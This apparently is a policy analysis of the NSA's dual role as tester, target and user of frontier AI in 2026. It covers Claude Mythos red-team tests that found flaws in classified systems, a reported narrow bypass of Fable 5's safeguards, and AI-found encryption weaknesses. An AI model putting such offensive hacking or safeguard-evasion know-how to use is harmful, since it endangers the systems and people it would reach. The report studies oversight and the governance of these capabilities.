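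CISA would be the natural civilian alternative, but it is badly weakened. According to the Brennan Center, the Trump administration has shed a third of CISA's workforce and pushed out almost every top career official, and the latest White House budget proposal would cut another $700 million. As of June, CISA had not had a Senate-confirmed head since Trump took office. The Brennan Center meant this as criticism of the administration, but CISA's weakness also makes the NSA a more sensible choice in the short run. It is a weak defence of that choice over a longer period, because the government could rebuild CISA. It also does not explain why CAISI, which already had tests and specialists, lost the lead.

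The NSA's supporters have a stronger case when they point to its skill. VandeHei may underrate CAISI by treating the NSA as the only capable federal tester, but few offices know as much as the NSA about how states hack. Himes's argument is about as strong. Both are reasons to give the NSA early access to models and a large part in testing them, but neither requires its director to have the final decision. Under TRAINS, the NSA took part in the work without that power.

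### Secrecy and the interest in attack

Most critics of the order object to secrecy or unchecked power, and would object almost as strongly if a civilian department ran the same classified process. Hickok complains that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, which have published criteria or records that courts and independent experts can eventually review. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to hide the framework "baffling". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the reasoning behind any result.

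Other critics worry more about politics. The Brennan Center asks who would prevail if the 30 days ran out while officials and a developer still disagreed, and whether companies that had donated to Trump could appeal directly to him. It wants Congress to set up and fund an independent testing authority. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election. Any of these abuses could involve an agency that has no hackers.

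The narrower complaint is that the NSA benefits from the same hacking ability that its director must judge as a danger. Commerce officials came close to saying this in May when they warned that other countries would see the tests as weaponised, as does Hickok when she predicts that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would put oversight of advanced AI under civilian leadership, according to Fortune (2026). This would address the NSA's interest in attack if the civilians made the final decision and had enough expertise to question what the agency told them.

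The two complaints need different remedies. If the White House published the framework, McGuire would have less to object to, but the NSA's director would still be judging models that the agency's hackers want. Moving the whole process to CISA while keeping it secret would largely remove the interest in attack, but nearly all the complaints about secrecy would remain.

But secrecy makes the NSA's interest in attack harder to police. The two problems overlap most in the framework's terms on "use", which should show whether testers may pass the flaws they find to the NSA's hackers. The government could publish those terms without revealing any test tasks, and Protect Democracy's lawsuit, which asks for the framework's text, could force it to.

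## Mythos at the NSA: one agency as tester, target and user

When the NSA's director became the judge of AI models' hacking ability in June 2026, the agency was already using one of the most capable models. According to press reports, during the spring and summer the NSA ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos against classified American systems, used the model to search Microsoft's software, and explored how it could help break into foreign networks. Most of the public information about this comes from anonymous officials.

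### April: a restricted model with the NSA on the list

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and limited access to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for a wider release. It named 12 of them. On 19 April Axios reported, citing two sources, that the NSA was using the model. Yet the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, had been trying since February to cut off Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". The sources did not make clear what the agency was using the model for. Most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws.

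Axios reported two days later that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, did not have the model. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Nothing suggests that the NSA kept CISA out. Anthropic chose who got access, and the turmoil at CISA may have slowed its own efforts. In Britain, the NSA's counterparts said they had access through the AI Security Institute, so they depended on the civilian tester.

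The NSA soon turned from its own systems to Microsoft's software. Officials told Bloomberg that the model's speed and efficiency had impressed the agency. But Curry points out that they did not say which bugs the model had found or whether the NSA already knew about any of them.

Suppose the NSA was keeping 20 flaws in Microsoft's products secret and Mythos found eight of them in a week. The agency would then know that other Mythos customers could find those eight too. Only the NSA can run this test, because nobody else has the list. The result would be a good reason to report the eight flaws to Microsoft, but also a reason to want Mythos to have fewer customers.

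### June: engineers from the supplier

In the first week of June, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had placed about six "forward-deployed" engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). TechRepublic reported that the engineers were showing NSA staff how to use the model and building custom applications.

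The report did not establish that the NSA had attacked anyone with Mythos. The engineers might have been helping with live operations or only helping to set up the model. Some retellings blurred this distinction. Semafor wrote that the agency was reportedly using Mythos "for hacking", while TechRepublic wrote that it had begun to explore offensive uses. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report, called the arrangement legally murky because of the Pentagon's label.

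The engineers could also affect the agency's tests without taking part in them. If Anthropic's staff have taught the NSA's testers how to get the most out of Mythos, and the testers then assess a rival model with only its manual, the rival will probably look less dangerous than it is. A fair comparison would need similar help from every developer, and no public report says whether the NSA has it.

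### What Warner said, and what the test was

On 11 June, at a hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed the claim to General Rudd, the NSA's director. *The Economist* printed the quotation on 14 June, and about a week later it spread on social media as a story about an AI that had hacked the NSA.

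IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* recounts that Shashank Joshi, the magazine's defence editor, then explained that the quotation was accurate but missing its context. Mythos had been part of a red-team exercise on the government's own networks. DiMolfetta adds that, according to Joshi, a US official said Warner had misunderstood Rudd.

On 23 June, an official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours. KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* carries the AP report, in which the official cautioned that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stressed that the account came from a single unnamed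 official and that nobody claimed the model had compromised a real system. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

Finding a flaw is very different from exploiting it. A model may notice a missing length check and still be unable to write a working exploit. Even with a working exploit, it may have to get past other defences to reach anything secret. Warner described a model that did all of this on most systems, while the official described one that quickly produced a list of weaknesses.

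Other basic facts are also uncertain:

- **The systems.** "Our classified systems" could mean the NSA's or the whole government's. The official told the Associated Press only that American intelligence agencies had run the tests with Anthropic.
- **The version.** Chomsky, in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, says that it was Mythos 5 but gives no evidence. The tests took place through Project Glasswing, which began in April with Mythos Preview, so an earlier version is at least as likely.
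- **The date.** Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* puts the test on 11 June, but that was the date of the hearing.
- **The conditions.** Tom's Hardware also says that testers paired Mythos with other tools in a simulated environment. No report says what access the model started with. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so a model running inside one has already got past the main obstacle that a foreign hacker would face.

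Britain's AI Security Institute gave a less dramatic assessment. It found that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on difficult tasks that no AI could complete until the previous year, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April. But the institute's test environment lacked the active defences of many well-protected systems, which made the tasks easier. If the NSA's exercise also lacked active defences, its result would have the same limitation.

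More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to the government asking it to lift its limits on Anthropic. They said Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and many said they regularly used other models for the same work. Their request gave them an interest in making Mythos sound ordinary. But other researchers could check their claim on published software, while nobody outside the government can check Warner's.

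### The limits and their removal

The letter concerned the Commerce Department's 12 June directive, which barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had widely released Fable, a more restricted version of Mythos, that month. The company said it had no practical way to sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

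Little public evidence supports Tom's Hardware's suggestion that the red-team test explained the ban. Anthropic said the government's letter did not specify the concern, and that officials had described to it only a narrow way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. By the company's account, this amounted to asking the model to examine some code and fix the faults, and it turned up a few minor, known bugs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 recklessly. The test could still have been a private reason for the ban.

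On 19 June some NSA analysts learned they would lose Mythos 5, according to one of DiMolfetta's two anonymous sources. The other source thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. Joshi's official said the red teams had lost access altogether because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing.

In late June the Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. The department did not say how many partners there were or how it had chosen them, according to GovConWire. On 30 June it lifted the limits on both models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the administration's repeated reversals.

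The NSA thus lost a model that Anthropic was willing to supply, at least in part because another department was worried about foreign users. NSA staff who remember that June have a practical reason to be careful about recommending limits, or to make sure any future limits exempt the agency.

### August: American and foreign networks

On 16 August the *New York Times* published the fullest account of how the NSA was using the model, which The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials said the agency could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The NSA was testing the defences of American military networks and looking for possible weaknesses in the networks of adversaries, including China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials said critical tests were under way to gauge how well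 Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks.

These officials were also anonymous, but there were several of them, and they agreed with the *Financial Times* that the agency wanted Mythos for attack as well as defence. The article does not report a successful break-in. Looking for weaknesses in a foreign network could mean probing the live network, or buying the same equipment and testing it in a laboratory. Laboratory testing would be easier to keep secret and less likely to cause a diplomatic incident.

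Senior NSA officials had argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's own systems. A senior official who had recently left the government argued for keeping the model for offensive use, saying that giving it up would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Intelligence officials had used the same phrase about zero-days when the Obama administration was deciding whether to give them up.

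### The agency as a target

If Mythos can find a way into classified networks, the NSA needs to know before an adversary gets a similar model. If the agency understated the danger in its own reports, it would mainly mislead the people who have to repair those networks. If Warner's account is even roughly right, the NSA's director told a senator about serious weaknesses in the systems he is responsible for protecting, which speaks well of his candour.

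An agency has the most reason to report honestly when the report stays inside the government. A public report would also reveal to adversaries that the networks are weak, and it might embarrass the agency. Bad results can be useful too, since they support requests for more money or more power over AI companies. Warner cited the test to argue for faster action before companies release their models. Rudd may have had no such purpose, but an agency that reports its own failures may still be serving its interests.

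Being a target also shapes what the NSA considers dangerous. The *New York Times* reported that in early August officials told the leading AI companies that the government would review new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons, break into classified American systems, or get into the networks that control nuclear weapons. These are sensible concerns, but a model incapable of all three could still enable a criminal to shut down a small hospital. An agency that judges danger by the threat to its own networks could miss that risk even if it reported honestly.

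If Warner was right about the test, Mythos could break into a classified system before the review existed, and it would have failed a review that rejected any model with that ability. Perhaps the agencies have since repaired the flaws, or perhaps officials care more about whether a model's safeguards hold. The answer may be in the framework, which is unpublished.

### The agency as a user

As a user, the NSA wants to keep Mythos, use it without obstruction and, in some cases, have exclusive access to it. Its wish to keep the model has already affected a procurement decision. The Pentagon says it has replaced Claude in close to 100% of the military systems that used the version for classified networks, but it let the NSA continue using Mythos. This was not a judgment about cyber risk, though the NSA provides expert advice on both procurement and cyber risk.

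The NSA also has a reason to want a version of the model that refuses fewer requests. Developers train models to turn down requests that look harmful, such as a request to break into somebody's network. These refusals annoy defenders who are testing their own systems, and they would make a model nearly useless to the agency's hackers.

If the NSA has its own version of the model, stricter safeguards on the public version don't hinder its work. The safeguards it recommends may well be justified, but it has no stake of its own in avoiding too many. If it has to use the public version, it has an incentive to recommend too few, because every new safeguard gets in the way of its own staff. An outsider judging whether the agency is likely to be too strict or too lenient about a model would want to know which version it uses.

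The third wish is for fewer other users. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report from the spring that the White House had rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies. About 50 organisations had it at the time, including the NSA. Officials worried about hacking, but also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. With fixed capacity and equal use, going from 50 to 120 organisations would have cut each one's share by 58%. Real use is far from equal, so the figure only illustrates why an existing customer might not welcome new ones.

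The White House made this decision, and there is no public evidence that the NSA asked for it. The decision didn't last long. By early June, Project Glasswing had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them defenders, so if anyone in the government was trying to preserve a monopoly for the NSA, they did not succeed.

### Orders to adopt and a quarrel with the supplier

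The national security memorandum of 5 June on adopting AI adds to the pressure on the NSA as a user. It calls for fast adoption and "deep, proactive partnerships". Anthropic's engineers were already inside the NSA by then, but the memorandum made close work with suppliers official policy. An NSA official who recommended keeping staff away from a new model until testers had finished with it would now be arguing against a presidential instruction.

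Rapid deployment makes this harder. A Pentagon official told the *New York Times* that the department had recently put a version of Google's Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release. Four days might be plenty if the NSA had already tested that model under the June order. Otherwise, its director could be ruling on a product that thousands of military staff were already using, and a severe finding would disrupt their work and embarrass whoever approved the product.

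The Pentagon and Anthropic have also disagreed over how the military may use Claude. Pentagon officials said that the company first presented them with 25 pages of restrictions. Anthropic eventually insisted on two restrictions, which ruled out domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded that Raytheon does not tell the military how to use its missiles. The Pentagon demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk when it refused.

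Neither of Anthropic's two conditions forbids hacking a foreign network, which may explain how the company could fight the Pentagon in court while helping the NSA. But the label made the agency's access uncertain. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control systems by 1 September, and within a month told them to stand by. Meanwhile, NSA staff who wanted to keep Mythos had to continue persuading their superiors that no other model would do.

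That argument could easily influence a risk verdict. An official who has spent months telling the Pentagon that Mythos is uniquely powerful will find it awkward to tell the White House that it is no more dangerous than its rivals. The Pentagon's leaders might also welcome a severe finding against a company they are trying to punish. The NSA's director answers to the defense secretary, so they could press for a harsh verdict while the agency's own hackers wanted a mild one. It is unclear how these pressures would balance out, and the balance would probably be different for Google or OpenAI.

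### Whether use changed a verdict

No public evidence shows that the NSA's use of Mythos changed a cyber risk verdict. The agency has not published a verdict on the model, and it is not publicly known whether Mythos counts as a covered frontier model. The Commerce Department set the June limits, which took a tool away from the agency. If the NSA's interests as a user had controlled the government's decisions, the limits would at least have exempted the agency from the start.

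The timing of the reversal is more suspicious. Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted partners within about two weeks, before it let the public use the weaker Fable 5. That order would have suited an agency that wanted the stronger model for itself, but also a careful official who trusted a few known organisations more than the general public. Commerce said that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the risks. The published accounts do not say whether the NSA asked for the change or was among those partners.

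To find out whether the NSA's reliance on Mythos biased its advice, an investigator with security clearance would need the dated results of the agency's tests on each version of the model, and any advice it sent to Commerce between 12 and 30 June. If the advice was in line with the results, the reliance probably made little difference. If the agency recommended restoring access when the results hadn't changed and the safeguards still failed, that would be real evidence of bias. The investigator would also want to know whether the people who ran the tests worked alongside those developing ways to use Mythos against foreign networks, and whether Anthropic's engineers helped both groups.

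## The December 2026 encryption findings and the request to pause research

While the NSA was exploring how Mythos could help it break into foreign networks, AI companies were telling it about weaknesses in encryption. The weaknesses mattered to the agency as both a codebreaker and a defender. The NSA asked the companies to pause their research, and in December 2026 it warned the public without naming the affected systems.

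### Private disclosures and a pause

The conversations began in the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to stop.

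Accounts of the pause differ. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a Reuters report in which two anonymous sources say that all three companies paused at the NSA's request. They said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was not sure that every company had complied. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites the *New York Times* as reporting that the agency wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. The research may therefore have stopped, or it may have continued with fewer people in close coordination with the NSA.

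### The published lattice result

On 30 November Anthropic published research on a kind of encryption that is only now coming into use. Most web encryption today depends on problems that a large quantum computer could solve. NIST has standardised replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, and the main ones depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points, in this case with hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy with a good description of the grid but not with a bad one, so the good description can serve as a secret key. To save time and space, the standards use "structured" lattices, which follow an extra pattern that an attacker might exploit.

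Anthropic's team used Claude to find an attack on lattice cryptography that would need a quantum computer far larger than anyone can build now, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026). The company said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic showed the work to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing it. Researchers also discussed it at a closed meeting at MIT in November.

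This result changes nothing for ordinary users today. If someone eventually built an enormous quantum computer, messages protected by the new standards might become readable, and software makers would have to replace their encryption again. Industry experts still said the research made it more urgent to adopt quantum-resistant encryption (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption*). That makes sense if the older kinds of encryption are likely to fail first.

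### The unpublished findings

The December alarm was about other weaknesses, in encryption that people already use. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had found these weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the "underlying mathematics" and "have always existed". They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. A programmer can repair a missing length check with one line of code, but weak mathematics is usually fixed with a larger key or a different method, which can take years to install everywhere.

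Neither company has named the affected methods, so outsiders have had to guess. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote in a post that Cloudflare had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He then retreated from this advice and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*).

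The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian collected other clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the encryption library of the programming language Go, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a curve used across much of the internet, was "broken", but he warned that cryptographers define the word differently from most people.

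The two meanings can differ greatly. Elliptic-curve encryption, like the Dual_EC generator, depends on nobody being able to recover *s* from P and *s*P. On a 256-bit curve, the best published method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A billion computers, each performing a billion steps a second, would need about 11 trillion years. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found a method that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but the same computers would still need about 40,000 years. A method that took 2⁸⁰ steps would take them two weeks.

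The public doesn't know where on this scale the findings fall, or even whether they concern elliptic curves. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

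If an attack did become practical, whoever had it might read private connections, impersonate websites or forge the signatures that authorize cryptocurrency transfers. They could also decrypt traffic recorded years earlier. Suppose a clinic sends a patient's diagnosis over the internet today and an intelligence service records the encrypted traffic. If the service can break that encryption in five years, it could read the diagnosis, which the patient can't change as they could a password. Many web connections already combine an elliptic curve with a lattice method, so an eavesdropper would have to break both, but others still rely on the older methods alone.

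### The statements of 2 to 5 December

On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which carry classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. Its press release, quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), referred to "a significant threat". The advice surprised Schneier because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new.

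The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a calmer joint statement the same day. It said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Strictly read, this allows for an immediate threat to a few targets, or a widespread threat later. The companies' statement three days afterwards was more reassuring, saying the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". British cybersecurity officials also confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery and said there was no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register that Tsai quotes.

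The NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had broken them. For systems that could not yet change, it suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit key. NIST rates such a key as about equal in strength to a 256-bit elliptic curve, so Valsorda's guess is reasonable if the NSA tolerates the RSA key but wants the curve removed. But Matishak and Martin point out that national security systems were not allowed to use any of the listed methods anyway. The NSA might therefore have published the same list without a secret finding.

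The timing is also ambiguous. Otto notes that a deadline in the NSA's existing plan for post-quantum encryption fell on 1 January, so operators could have expected a reminder around then. President Trump had already ordered agencies in June to finish switching to it by 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Still, the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's advice on the day it appeared.

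NIST, which is responsible for the civilian encryption standards, did not sign the joint statement but posted its own at 5:33 p.m. the next day (NIST, 2026). According to Soghoian, NIST was confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research that Anthropic had reported, and it promised an earlier date for retiring the older standards. But it did not name any algorithms, and its confidence seems to refer to the published lattice work, not the secret findings.

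*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that by 5 December the government and the companies were coordinating their messages to calm the public. Anthropic and OpenAI issued their statement that day and promised to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse. The companies also said they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

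### Proposed rules and models held back

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA wanted more than a temporary pause. It had sent AI companies proposed rules that would require people in the industry to have American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The rules would also have companies limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms. The NSA was considering requiring that it get a "first look" at any significant codebreaking results.

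Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. If the government imposed clearances, they would be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when officials tried and failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs. The June order on AI models would not provide the legal authority, because its section on testing rules out compulsory licensing.

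That order offers the government early access to models. A "first look" would go further by covering what a company's own researchers discover with those models. China's two-day reporting rule for software flaws has a similar effect.

VandeHei reported the same day that the administration had "rejected or pulled back" several models, but he named none of them, so the claim is hard to assess. They may include the Anthropic and OpenAI models whose release the government limited in June. If there were others, the voluntary framework has led to refusals that no outsider can examine. It is also unclear whether codebreaking ability was the reason in any of these cases, and VandeHei could not explain why officials kept this scrutiny secret.

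### Evidence that the NSA was protecting the public

VandeHei reports that the NSA published its warning sooner than the three companies had expected, and that all three welcomed it. If "summer" means any time before late September, the government had known for at least ten weeks by 2 December. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and replacing encryption takes much longer than installing a patch, so a delay of a few months would not be unusual.

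The advice may also hinder the agency's own spying. If its codebreakers can exploit weaknesses in older encryption, every foreign target that follows the advice becomes harder to read. The guidance applies first to America's own classified systems, so if the NSA were steering people towards encryption it can secretly break, as someone who remembers Dual_EC might suspect, it would be endangering the secrets it is supposed to protect.

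The pause also has a defensive purpose. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress against encryption. If a company stops looking for attacks, there are fewer for China to steal, and keeping the affected methods secret gives other researchers fewer clues about where to look.

On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called encryption "a little bit of special case" and said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. VandeHei called the government's handling of the episode "smart, proactive thinking". Rob Joyce, the former NSA hacking chief, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian reports that Joyce considered the change to new encryption a strategic priority, not an emergency.

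The companies' approval is weaker evidence about the NSA's motives than it looks, because they are not independent of the government. Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, and they need its goodwill when they release models. The White House also promoted their statement alongside one from the Director of National Intelligence.

A self-interested agency would also have had reason to issue the warning. Two companies had separately found weaknesses in widely used encryption within a few months. Even an agency that had been exploiting those weaknesses for years could no longer assume that only it knew about them, and it would have had good reason to get its own side's systems changed quickly. The NSA's 2020 report of a Windows certificate flaw raised the same difficulty in judging motive.

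### Evidence that it was protecting a codebreaking lead

The pause and the proposed rules give more reason for suspicion than the warning does. If private researchers stop and the NSA continues, the agency's lead in codebreaking grows. Seeing each new attack first would give it time to use the attack before anyone defended against it. Requiring clearances could also exclude many of the people best able to check the agency's claims. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work once the government classified it.

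Limits on commercial models would affect outside experts in a similar way. Anthropic and OpenAI are already increasing the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used encryption. Those safeguards hinder criminals, but also academics checking whether a standard is sound. An agency with its own less restricted version of a model would not have that problem.

Soghoian has argued most directly against the NSA's control of the subject. He thinks telling AI companies to stop cryptographic research is unwise and will not work, and that the government's process for weighing secrecy against safety is biased. He told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work instead, because "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". But he credits the NSA as the most useful source of technical information so far, and does not claim to know whether the agency had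 found the weaknesses first.

Anthropic and OpenAI share part of Soghoian's objection. In their statement, they cite cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry leaders and independent experts insist research controls would harm national security.

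The reported figures support them to some extent. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers kept working on encryption throughout, the pause used up about two thirds of that lead. This is only a rough guide, because a lead in general AI ability may not mean an equal lead in codebreaking. But the longer the pause lasts, the harder it is to justify as a way to stay ahead of China.

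Before the findings were public, two members of Congress had taken positions that bear on the proposed rules. Representative Jim Himes argued that the NSA needs the most capable hacking tools, an argument that would support giving it early access to codebreaking results. Senator Ted Budd asked that CAISI publish research where possible, a request that would conflict with a rule reserving cryptographic results for people with clearances.

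The silence about which systems are affected could serve either defense or attack. IBM's silence in the 1970s about differential cryptanalysis did not expose DES users, because DES already resisted the attack. The methods affected in 2026, however, are in use. General advice to replace older encryption will eventually cover them, but a hospital with three technicians cannot use it to decide which systems to replace first. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade, with outages and high costs. The secrecy protects less now that Valsorda and others have begun guessing publicly which systems are affected.

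The warning looks mainly protective on the evidence so far. The proposed rules are harder to defend because they would give the NSA a lasting advantage, while foreign researchers could undo the protection the rules provide.

### Facts that could settle the question

How to judge the NSA's conduct depends largely on when it first knew of the weaknesses. If it learned of them from the companies in the summer, it acted fairly quickly. If it had known for years, it let American banks and hospitals rely on encryption it knew to be weak, and spoke up only when others found out. The NSA had not approved the listed methods for national security systems, but that proves little about what it knew, because an agency guarding secrets that must last for decades would want a wide safety margin anyway. As Soghoian says, only people with access to classified information can answer the question of when it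 knew.

It also matters when NIST's cryptographers learned of the unpublished findings. VandeHei says the companies told CAISI, which is part of NIST, but CAISI tests AI models and does not write encryption standards. If CAISI passed the details on at once, NIST could judge for itself whether the NSA was telling the public enough. If the cryptographers heard only in late November, the NSA had been the government's only source of expert advice for months, much as it was when NIST adopted Dual_EC. NIST's new timetable may provide a clue, since the methods it retires first could be the ones it is most worried about.

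It is also not publicly known whether the government used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The process is better suited to a flaw in a product, which the vendor can patch, than to a mathematical weakness that thousands of products share. The companies also already knew about these weaknesses, so the government could not have kept them entirely to itself. It could still have asked the VEP's board whether to tell the public which methods were affected. A record of that vote would show whether the departments that do no hacking agreed to withhold that information. If the companies had disclosed their findings under non-disclosure agreements, officials might have treated the findings as exempt from the process.

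The text of the proposed rules would show more about what the NSA intends to do with future findings. A one-week first look, with NIST informed on the same day, would allow time for an orderly warning. If the rules set no time limit and left publication to the NSA, the agency could keep an attack secret for as long as it was useful. The rules should also show whether the agency's codebreakers may use what the companies submit. If the NSA continued its own research during the pause, that would not prove a selfish motive, because its classified computers may be safer from Chinese spies than a company's. Records showing that it gave new attacks to its codebreakers before NIST heard of them would be much stronger evidence of one.

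## Ways to separate the assessor from the attacker

In 2013, Obama's Review Group proposed that the United States have a cybersecurity agency that doesn't work for its codebreakers. Germany and France already have such agencies. An AI company that found a weakness in encryption could report it to either one, and the report would go to defenders whose director doesn't run spying operations. But both agencies still have ties to parts of the state that hack, and neither has as much influence over advanced AI models as the NSA.

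### Germany's BSI and the interior ministry

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) grew out of the cipher department of the country's foreign intelligence service and became a civilian agency in 1991. Its staff of about 1,700 protect federal networks, warn the public, set standards and certify security products.

The BSI reports to the interior ministry, which also oversees the federal police and ZITiS, an office that develops technical tools for the police and other security agencies. German police may legally hack suspects' phones, so the same minister supervises people who want to use a phone's security flaws and people who would want its maker to fix them.

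In November 2024, the BSI's president told parliament that the ministry's remit contained an existing conflict of interest between public security and information security (Plattner, 2024, *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung des Innenausschusses des Deutschen Bundestages*). She wanted the law to say that the BSI works independently on scientific and technical grounds, and to end its duty to report to the ministry when it advises other departments, but she did not ask for the BSI to leave the ministry. She also suggested that the ministry tell parliament every two years how it had supervised the BSI and what individual instructions it had given. The NSA's director could report to Congress in the same way whenever a superior asked for a different verdict on a model.

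German politicians have argued for years about the BSI's independence. In *Cybersicherheit*, Kipker (2023) quotes a promise by the parties then in government to make the BSI more independent. The BSI has pointed out that it also protects the computers of courts, whose independence the constitution guarantees. In January 2025, the industry association Bitkom (2025) judged that a draft law gave the BSI more technical independence but left it subordinate to the ministry. A Bundestag paper from the current parliament still includes demands for more independence and for a way of handling software flaws that respects the constitution.

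A 2026 government bill, as printed by the Bundestag, would give the federal police and the BSI new powers to stop cyberattacks, which could make the conflict worse. The think tank interface wrote in *Germany's new Cyber Active Defense Law*, its statement on an earlier draft, that the interior ministry wanted powers "to strike back, even abroad". Bitkom (2026) accepted that the state needs to be able to do more but warned that the measures allow deep intrusions into computer systems. Police need security flaws to break into attackers' servers, so the minister responsible for the BSI would have more reason to leave some unfixed.

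The BSI's work on AI has mostly been about whether products are secure, and much less about how well models can hack. In 2021 it published criteria for auditing AI services sold through the cloud. It can criticize AI companies bluntly because it has no hackers who would be hurt by losing access to their models. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026) reports that Plattner considers the industry's voluntary commitments inadequate.

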